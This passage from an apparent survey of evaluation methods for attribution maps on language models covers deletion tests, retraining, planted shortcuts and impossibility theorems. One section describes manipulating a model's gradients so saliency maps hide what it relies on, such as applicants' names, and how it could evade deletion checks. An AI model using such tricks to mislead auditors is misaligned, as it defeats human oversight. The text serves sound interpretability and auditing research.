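Every method clearly beat random scores on insertion, but the plain gradient and integrated gradients barely beat them on deletion. The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. On deletion, attention scored 0.257 and DeepLIFT 0.196 for long film reviews, while attention scored 0.239 and DeepLIFT 0.296 for the yes/no questions. Value Zeroing has an advantage on deletion because it makes much the same kind of change as the test.

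### Text the model has never seen

After one deletion, the example review reads "not a film", which few people would write. After many deletions, or with zero vectors in place of words, the input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output then partly reflects how it handles damaged text.

For instance, a classifier trained only on complete reviews might predict "negative" whenever a text has words missing. Removing almost any word from a positive review would then change the prediction, so a random map would score well. On negative reviews, even a perfect map would appear to fail, because the prediction would stay negative whichever words were removed.

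In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") that deals with this problem. It removes the highest-scoring parts of every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed parts held information the task needs.

But ROAR tests a new model, not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose "awful" and "dreadful" always appear together in the training reviews, and the original model uses only "awful". A faithful map highlights "awful". After ROAR removes it, the new model learns to use "dreadful" and is just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. The gaps left by removed words can also reveal a review's label. If a method tends to remove the last word of negative reviews and the first word of positive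 ones, the new model can classify reviews by where the gap is.

In 2021, a group led by Andreas Madsen adapted ROAR to text and removed tokens in several rounds. Making a new map after each round can solve the problem of "awful" and "dreadful", because the second map would highlight "dreadful" and the next round would remove it. According to Bastings and colleagues, Madsen's group found that a method's performance depended on the task. The bigger obstacle now is the amount of computation required. Testing five methods at nine levels of removal takes 45 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model trained from scratch.

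### Counting only familiar changes

Madsen also worked on a 2026 proposal that avoids retraining for each test by preparing the model in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a map as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict how much the output will change after an intervention, to within a chosen tolerance.
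- Validity: the intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

With a tolerance of 0.5, a map meets the first condition if it predicts that removing a word will lower a logit by 2 and the logit actually falls by 1.7. The second condition rules out zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks for most models, because those models were never trained on them.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masking because it is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so training covers many patterns of gaps. Each token's score is the drop in the logit when a mask replaces that token.

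Training the model on masked texts solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs better than ROAR does, because the model being tested is the one people will use. Even with this training, however much of it there is, a map can still be wrong about the effect of masking. As with leave-one-out, two sentences that state the same date would both score 0, wrongly implying that masking both would have no effect.

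A trained mask also changes what a score means. A model that is good at filling gaps can guess "Tower" after "Eiffel", so masking "Tower" may hardly affect the prediction. The low score would show that the word was easy to guess, not that the model ignored it.

The larger limitation is that most people want to explain existing models that learned to predict the next token from complete text. For those models, the proposal is mainly a reason to distrust deletion tests. Fine-tuning with masks could make such a test valid for the fine-tuned model, but not for the original.

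### When larger scores win

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a different remedy for damaged text. Instead of removing exactly the top k tokens, their tests treat each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test, Soft-NS, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and replaces the rest with zero vectors. The comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC, removes each token with that probability instead. Both compare the model's new next-token probabilities with the original ones, using a distance D that is 0 if they are identical:

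Soft-NS = [D(empty) − D(kept tokens)] / D(empty), or 0 if this is negative

Soft-NC = D(text after removal) / D(empty)

Here "empty" means an input made entirely of zero vectors. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in these tests. For a text of 100 tokens, the sufficiency test keeps about 60 tokens for a map with an average score of 0.6, but only about 20 for a map with an average of 0.2. The text kept for the first map will usually produce an output closer to the original because more of it is left. This can happen even if both maps rank the tokens identically, with every score in the first three times as large as in the second.

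The same map has an advantage in the comprehensiveness test, which removes 60 tokens instead of 20. In the extreme case, a map gives every token a score of 1, so one test keeps the whole text and the other removes all of it. The map scores 1 on both, although it doesn't show which tokens matter.

The original tests gave these results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method.

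| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, and Value Zeroing, which kept the fewest words, came last. This ranking is hard to explain except by the number of words kept. The evidence that the number of words removed affects Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores removed the most words on that metric but did no better than integrated gradients.

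### The correction

Huang and Chan's solution is to make every map keep the same expected share of the tokens, π. They raise each score s to a power α:

new score = s^α

and choose α separately for each map so that the average new score is π. A power above 1 lowers the scores, and a power below 1 raises them.

| | Original scores | Average | α | New scores | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
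| Map A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.81, 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Map B | 0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 |

Both maps now keep about 40% of the tokens, and the order within each map is unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. But the correction cannot raise a score of exactly 0, so a map that gives half the tokens a 0 cannot keep more than half of them.

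The correction also doesn't make the inputs natural, because a removed token still becomes a zero vector, even though the choice of tokens is random. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from real text.

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. In each layer it uses, it scores token i as

max(0, Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c)

where vᵢ is the value vector at the token's position, λᵢ measures how well the token's key matches the query at the position of the prediction, and w_c is the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to number c in the attention output. It then combines the layers. A map for a film review took 0.32 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing. But Bastings and Filippova's objection to attention weights applies here too, because Grad-ELLM credits everything in a value vector to the token at that position.

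These are the corrected results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over five datasets. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
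| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |

The correction works for sufficiency, where random scores no longer come near the top, but random scores beat three established methods for comprehensiveness. On the smaller models, Huang and Chan found that methods generally outperformed random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. They don't know whether the maps ranked the top tokens badly or the model needed more context to do the task.

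The case for Grad-ELLM is much weaker than the case for the corrected test. Grad-ELLM had the best average for comprehensiveness on this model and on both smaller ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but on one of the smaller models it won by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, its lead came from the yes/no questions, and attention, DeepLIFT and Value Zeroing all did better on average across the other four datasets. Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each dataset and model, based on its results in this same test, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

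### Randomizing the model

A map that explains a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. That network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so it does no better than guessing on new images.

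The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. People had liked its maps because they were sharp, but the maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

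The verdict on gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Consider a linear model of an image with four pixels, two of them black:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.8 |
| Random weight | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
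| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.9 |

If we ignore the signs, both maps rank the pixels the same way, because a black pixel scores 0 whatever its weight. If we keep the signs, the two lit pixels swap places in the ranking. In the experiments, a bird was still visible in the maps after several parts of the network had been randomized, but the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero almost immediately. A person who looked only at the shapes could mistake a map of a useless network for a real explanation.

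Researchers still use the test but take some care over how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular measure because Binder and colleagues found in 2023 that similarity can stay deceptively high when features of the input remain after the randomization.

Passing a randomization test is only weak evidence that a map is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such maps, calls these tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that drew random maps, using the model's weights only as the seed, would pass because new weights would produce a completely different map.

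### The same tests on text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with a BERT classifier of film reviews. On images, integrated gradients maps again showed the outline of the picture when the weights were random. On text, the median similarity between the maps before and after randomization was close to zero. Training on shuffled labels also produced visibly different maps.

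The difference comes from the last step of the calculation, which multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. For a picture, that distance is nearly a copy of the picture. For text, it is a vector of hundreds of numbers per token with no visible pattern, and adding up the products lets positive and negative values cancel, so the final score keeps little of the input's own structure.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their measures over only ten examples, but the explanation is convincing, so a method's failure on images is not a reason to reject it for text. However, the same method does poorly on BERT in the planted-shortcut test below.

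### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues blamed the saliency methods for a result caused by the test images. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each image, so even a random network responds to it. A trained network also responds to it, because the digit determines the right answer. Both maps should therefore highlight the digit, and their similarity doesn't show that the method ignores the model.

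Researchers designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the object from one group of classes and ignore the other object. An untrained network's map covered both photographs. The trained network's map covered only the espresso, whether it was made with the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. In another task, they added a rectangle or circle to pictures of digits and trained one network to recognize the shape and another to recognize the digit. Both methods highlighted the object each network was trained to recognize.

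So guided backpropagation isn't completely independent of the model, and the test's result depends on the task. But the original warning still holds for a developer debugging an ordinary image classifier, because on ordinary pictures the method gave almost the same map for trained and random networks.

Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed it on the new tasks. Their experiments suggest a better approach, because they built the tasks themselves and so knew which inputs a correct map should highlight.

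### Planting the evidence

Bastings and colleagues used the same principle for text. A shortcut is a simple rule that a model learns from accidental patterns in its training data, such as treating "3 out of 10" as proof of a negative review. They planted three kinds:

- Single token: one of two new tokens, #0 or #1, gives the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 gives the label only if a third new token is also present.
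- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 appear, and the first one gives the label.

They inserted these tokens into copies of real examples, changed the labels to match, and added the copies to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. For the last two kinds, they also put single planted tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model had to learn the full rule.

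They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test examples where only the planted tokens gave the label, models trained with the shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The score is precision, the share of a map's top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens in the rule. If only one token of a planted pair is in the top two, the map's precision is 0.5. The table shows results for film reviews averaging 20 tokens. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, here in both directions. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the text.

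| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
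| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The size of the gradient was almost perfect on BERT, although many researchers had dismissed it as too crude. Gradient × input found every single token in the LSTM but missed most of them in BERT. A method could also pass the easiest test and fail a slightly harder one. On longer film reviews in the LSTM, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens but only 0.35 for tokens in context.

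### Small settings, large differences

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how Bastings and colleagues turned each token's vector of gradients into one number. The L2 norm measures the vector's length, while the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel. On BERT, using the mean instead of the L2 norm reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages in a study from the same year, found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

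Integrated gradients was just as sensitive to its settings. For single tokens in long reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with a mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with a zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token that fills up short texts. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask-token score from 0.99 to 0.80. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, so more computation would not have fixed a poor baseline.

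LIME needed enough altered copies to be precise. For ordered pairs in long reviews, its precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. LIME usually worked better with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT's fine-tuning on reviews included unknown words but no masks. If so, the mask token had become an unusual input for BERT, even though it was common in BERT's earlier training. That would support Madsen and colleagues' second condition.

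These comparisons come from a single training run for each model, so small gaps may be due to chance, though a fall from 0.99 to 0.41 is unlikely to be. The planted tokens are also unusually easy to learn from, because they never occur elsewhere and always indicate the right label when the rule applies. A method that misses them will probably miss subtler shortcuts too, and even one that finds them may miss a real shortcut.

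The ranking of methods did not carry over to newer models. In Arras and colleagues' test of subjects and verbs, the gradient norm was also the best method for BERT, but it barely beat random scores on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Known evidence for generative models

Planting evidence is easier when a model answers from a prompt, because the evidence can go into the prompt without retraining. Wang and colleagues, for example, hid malicious instructions in long documents.

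*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) gives language models a few worked examples of a task, one of which is more informative than the rest, and tests whether maps rank that example highest. The gradient norm often did better than integrated gradients and attention weights, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews, then altered activations inside a language model to trace their effect. It found that early layers add information to the names and that attention heads in later layers use them to change the prediction. The paper introduces a method that scores tokens through those heads, and reports that it separates shortcuts from other words better than the alternatives. Because the method came from the same experiments, it needs to be tested on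 other kinds of shortcut.

Both checks that Bastings and colleagues made are still necessary with generative models. For example, a language model tested on the science passages that Pramanik and colleagues built may have learned the answer in training, so a faithful map could assign little importance to the passage. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model fails without the passage.

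One way to test a map is to put a made-up fact in the prompt, so that we know which words the answer depends on. If the prompt states that a locker's code is 4817, the model has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from that sentence, and the map should highlight it. Changing the code in the prompt and checking that the answer changes would confirm the source. This tests only whether a map can find text that the model copies. It doesn't show how well the map would do when the model has to combine several facts or judge tone, because nobody knows in advance how much each word should count in those cases.

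## Why can a carefully made map still mislead?

Even a map that passes the tests in the previous section can mislead, because its scores may not measure what the reader wants to know. For example, a loan applicant who sees a high score for income may infer that a slightly higher income would improve the chance of approval. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guesses when the scores come from integrated gradients or from SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

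### The same score for opposite behaviour

The proof covers every method that has two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline can be one neutral input, as in integrated gradients, or a whole set of examples, as in SHAP.

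The second property, linearity, concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

If a model adds together a separate function of each input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get if its function were the whole model. "Linear" describes the method here, so the functions themselves can be curved.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal f(x) minus the output at the baseline. The table compares three functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

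| Function | At 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | −1 | 1 |
| 3x − 1 up to 0.5, then x | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two functions both go from 0 to 1, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the first and lowers the second, which peaked at 0.75. The third function matches the first from 0.5 upwards, yet its score is twice as high because it starts from −1.

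The general proof works the same way. We choose any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and build a model for each that depends on a single feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score depends only on the model's output at the input and its average output over the baseline. We can therefore adjust each model outside the neighbourhood of the input until both get the same score, so someone who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

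Suppose this person answers "falling" with probability q whenever the score is 1. The answer is right with probability q for the falling function and 1 − q for the rising one. These add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues also state the theorem as a limit on a sum. A test's sensitivity and specificity, each measured on the model where the test does worst, can't add up to more than 1.

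### When the theorem applies

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature has to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has to extend beyond the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models has to include the bent functions, as it does for ordinary neural networks. If the user already knows that the model is a weighted sum, the theorem doesn't apply and the usual methods give the right answer.

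Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, because a worst-case result would matter less if such functions were rare. They used models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They report that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the rate is about 31%.

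However, the condition in the paper's main text, that xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline, is not sufficient. A baseline fixed at 0.9 satisfies it for n = 2, but the sign is then wrong less than 1% of the time. The stated range holds if the baseline averages zero. The counterexample also shows how much the result depends on the distance to the baseline, since a contribution measured from a nearby point behaves much like a slope.

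Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether saliency methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests used individual pixels as features, which is a harsh standard because a single pixel rarely matters. None of the experiments used a language model.

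The best defence of complete methods is that their scores are correct answers to a different question. Both x and 3x − 2x² really do fall by 1 when the input goes from 1 to 0. People who study prompts also tend to ask what a word's presence did, not what slightly more of the word would do. But they may ask about a different word:

| Word in the review | Output of model 1 | Output of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
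| Mask token | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| great | 2 | −1 |

"Good" scores 1 in both models when compared with the mask. This correctly describes the effect of masking the word, but replacing it with "great" would raise the output of one model and lower that of the other. The gradient doesn't solve this problem either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but replacing one word with another usually changes the embedding a lot. When several words interact, even a complete score may not match the effect of deletion, as in the two sentences with the same release date.

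### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the map is supposed to tell us, then changing the input accordingly and running the model again. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, for instance, we can try n random changes and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε within a distance δ is

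1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has a 40% chance of success, so the chance of finding the effect within five tries is about 92%. There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can vary together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. They describe the method as a starting point that works in principle but can be very inefficient.

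Testing an edit to a prompt may take only one run of the model. A developer who wonders whether "great" would have changed the answer can substitute it and find out. But it's hard to know which edits to try, because a prompt of 12,000 tokens has 12,000 possible deletions of one token and about 72 million deletions of two. A map can suggest where to begin, even if its scores don't predict the result of every edit.

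### Features that can replace each other

Another problem arises when someone uses one model's map to draw conclusions about a whole class of models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three desirable properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a higher score than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
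- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model trained in this way.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

The theorem assumes that some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first of two correlated features, while others produce one that relies more on the second. The proof is short. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong for the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature.

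Nearly everything depends on this assumption, so it matters how often it holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset with different random seeds. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50%. But correlation alone was not enough to cause swaps. In a dataset of real loans, the three correlated pairs of features never swapped places, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

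In a wider survey, 52 of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of runs. Some of the instability in the breast cancer experiment came from using a different test set for each model. When every model used the same test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Unstable rankings could matter in practice. In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on loan applications with five correlated measures of income. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason for the refusal depending on which model produced the explanation.

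The proposed solution is to average the scores over many models and report a tie when features are interchangeable. In the breast cancer data, the two measures of nucleus size still swapped places 29.8% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but only 50 models were available. If no model was repeated within an average, every average of 50 used the same models, so the rate had to be zero.

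### Does this apply to tokens?

Running the same deterministic attribution method twice on the same model and prompt gives the same scores, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise. If another training run produces a model that relies on a different word, the two models' maps can differ and both be accurate. Caraker and colleagues similarly describe a ranking from a single model as faithful to that model but not replicable.

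They also argue that scores for individual inputs are at least as unstable on average as overall rankings, but this doesn't follow in general. Suppose that on half the inputs, feature A scores about 10 and feature B about 1, and on the other half the scores are reversed. Both features average about 5.5 over all inputs, so a little noise from retraining can change their overall order, but it won't change their order on any individual input.

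Words also don't fit the theorem neatly, because the theorem assumes a fixed set of features with a measurable correlation between them. A closer match would be training reviews in which "awful" and "dreadful" nearly always appear together. One model might learn to rely on "awful" and another on "dreadful", and their maps would differ even if they made the same predictions. This is another reason to compare several training runs before attributing a difference between two maps to the training data.

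In one small test on text, Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked the words by the attention they received. In 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, the order changed in more than 10% of the models. With five models, one disagreement is enough to pass that threshold. When they added random noise to the attention weights of an existing model, 88% of pairs passed the threshold, but the noise was much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning.

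The preprint states that explanations of language models face "the same impossibility", but its limitations section more accurately calls this test preliminary evidence, not a formal extension. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, which is why the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to them. The preprint wrongly describes that theorem as proving that the two properties can't coexist.

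### When methods disagree

Two methods can also disagree about the same model and input, as they did about the word "eastwood" in a film review. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) gives a more recent case where the choice of method could have changed a scientific conclusion.

Proietti and colleagues used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. A linear model predicted each person's brain activity from a language model's activations on the same text. They then used integrated gradients to score each word by its effect on the error of this prediction, and compared these scores with scores for next-word prediction error. In most models, the important words for next-word prediction were near the end of the context, with a second peak at the beginning.

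In Llama3.2-1B, by contrast, the important words formed a series of peaks at separate distances from the end, and the peaks for brain activity fell where next-word prediction had troughs. This pattern was weak evidence about how Llama processes text. Gradient × input also produced it, but it disappeared with SmoothGrad, with a context of 80 words instead of 640, and when Proietti and colleagues used a second dataset of people listening to radio stories. Qwen2-1.5B, which has a similar design, didn't show the pattern.

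Proietti and colleagues conclude that the peaks came from an interaction between the model and this particular text, amplified by raw gradients, and were not a stable property of Llama. This is sensible, but the SmoothGrad result alone would not establish it, because smoothing removes fine detail whether or not the detail is real. They also averaged integrated gradients over only five noisy copies with five steps each, compared with 20 steps for ordinary integrated gradients, so the noise was not the only difference. The second dataset and the shorter contexts are better evidence that the pattern was not general, but it could still have been real for the original text. A more direct test would be to replace the words at the peaks, then those in the troughs, and compare the effects on the prediction.

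The opposite happened with Mamba-1.4B, a model that doesn't use attention. For next-word prediction, the other two methods showed a clear peak at the beginning of the context, but integrated gradients did not. Proietti and colleagues take this to mean that the peak is present but unstable under integrated gradients. A majority vote among the methods would accept both Mamba's early peak and Llama's series of peaks. That would be a weak test, because all three methods use gradients and this version of SmoothGrad averages integrated gradients, so they can easily share the same mistake.

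The strongest reply to worries about disagreement between methods is that a study's main findings can hold across them. With all three methods, the words that mattered most for brain activity overlapped little with those that mattered most for next-word prediction. Brain activity also depended on a wider range of words in the middle and late layers. Other findings depended more on the method. With integrated gradients, the beginning of the context mattered more for next-word prediction than for brain activity, but SmoothGrad reversed this in three models (Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Zamba2-1.2B).

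Proietti and colleagues also checked the maps by replacing the highest-scoring words with random ones. Replacing these words greatly increased the error in next-word prediction, while replacing randomly chosen words had little effect. For predictions of brain activity, replacing randomly chosen words made the predictions substantially worse, and replacing the top words did as much harm or more. The check is therefore more convincing for next-word prediction than for brain activity, where the maps can at best show which words mattered somewhat more than others.

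Methods can also legitimately disagree when they measure different things, such as the slope and the contribution of 3x − 2x² in the table above. If they are meant to answer the same question, at least one is wrong, and only a further test of the model can show which.

### Gradients that someone has manipulated

The misleading maps described so far all came from models that no one had tampered with. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes how an attacker could alter a model so that its predictions stay nearly the same while its gradients point to words the attacker chose.

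A small addition to a model's output can have a large effect on its gradients if it varies quickly enough. For instance, take the model f = 3a + b with both inputs equal to 1, and add the term

0.01 · sin(1000 · (a − b))

This term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its gradient at the input is 10 for a and −10 for b. The table shows how this affects three methods with a zero baseline.

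| Method | Original: a | Original: b | Altered: a | Altered: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 1 | 13 | −9 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 13 | −9 |
| Removing one input | 3 | 1 | 3.01 | 0.99 |

Integrated gradients doesn't remove the distortion here because a and b are equal along the whole path from the baseline, so the gradient of the added term is the same at every step. The scores still add up to 4, as completeness requires, but completeness constrains only the total. SmoothGrad would remove nearly all of the distortion if it added independent noise to the two inputs, because the term's gradient changes sign over very short distances.

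The 2020 paper did this with a second network, called a Facade classifier, which can be merged with any model. The merged model makes predictions similar to the original's, but its gradients come mainly from the added network. The researchers made the gradients focus on the first token or on stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") in models that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

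The misleading gradients made saliency maps, HotFlip and Input Reduction much less effective. HotFlip uses gradients to find small changes to the text that alter a prediction, and Input Reduction repeatedly removes the least important words.

A company could, in principle, use this method to hide its model's use of applicants' names by making the maps highlight harmless words instead. Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't expose the change, because the predictions would hardly differ. Anyone who relies on gradient maps to audit a model therefore has to trust whoever supplied the weights or check the maps in another way.

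The attack requires access to the weights and a deliberate effort to deceive, so it doesn't show that gradients are misleading in ordinary models. An auditor can compare the maps with the effects of removing words, which the added term barely changed in the example. But an attacker could prepare for that by training the model to recognise texts with masks or missing words and to behave differently on them. Replacing one ordinary name with another would be harder for the model to detect, because both versions would look like normal applications.

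### How people misread maps

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate scores. A natural mistake is to read a score of zero as proof that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

Suppose rule A raises the measured benefit by 0.1 when it is the only rule, but lowers it by 0.1 when rule B also applies. The Shapley value averages these two effects and gives A a score of 0. But if the trial currently uses both rules, dropping A would raise the measured benefit by 0.1. The score is a correct average, but it would mislead someone who used it to decide whether to drop A.

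The way a text map is drawn can also mislead readers. If software shades each map relative to its highest score, a map whose top score is 0.001 can look as striking as one whose top score is 5. Long words cover more of the page than short ones, so they may seem more important at the same shade. If a model splits a word into three tokens that score 0.4 each, all three look paler than a neighbouring word that scores 0.9, although the split word's total is 1.2. Adding up each word's token scores, as Proietti and colleagues did, avoids this last problem.

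People are also poor judges of how much a map has helped them. The students in Yin and Neubig's study rated contrastive ablation maps useful much more often than ordinary ones, but their guesses about GPT-2 were hardly more accurate with the contrastive maps.

Experts can also interpret the same map differently, as the two readers of Tan and colleagues' maps often did before they discussed their definitions. A shared standard makes readings consistent, but two readers can still agree on a plausible explanation that the model's behaviour doesn't support.

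People can still learn from maps. The chess players in Puri and colleagues' study solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without any. For text, a direct way to test a reader's understanding is to ask them to predict, for example, whether the answer will change if the highlighted word is deleted, and then to delete the word and run the model.
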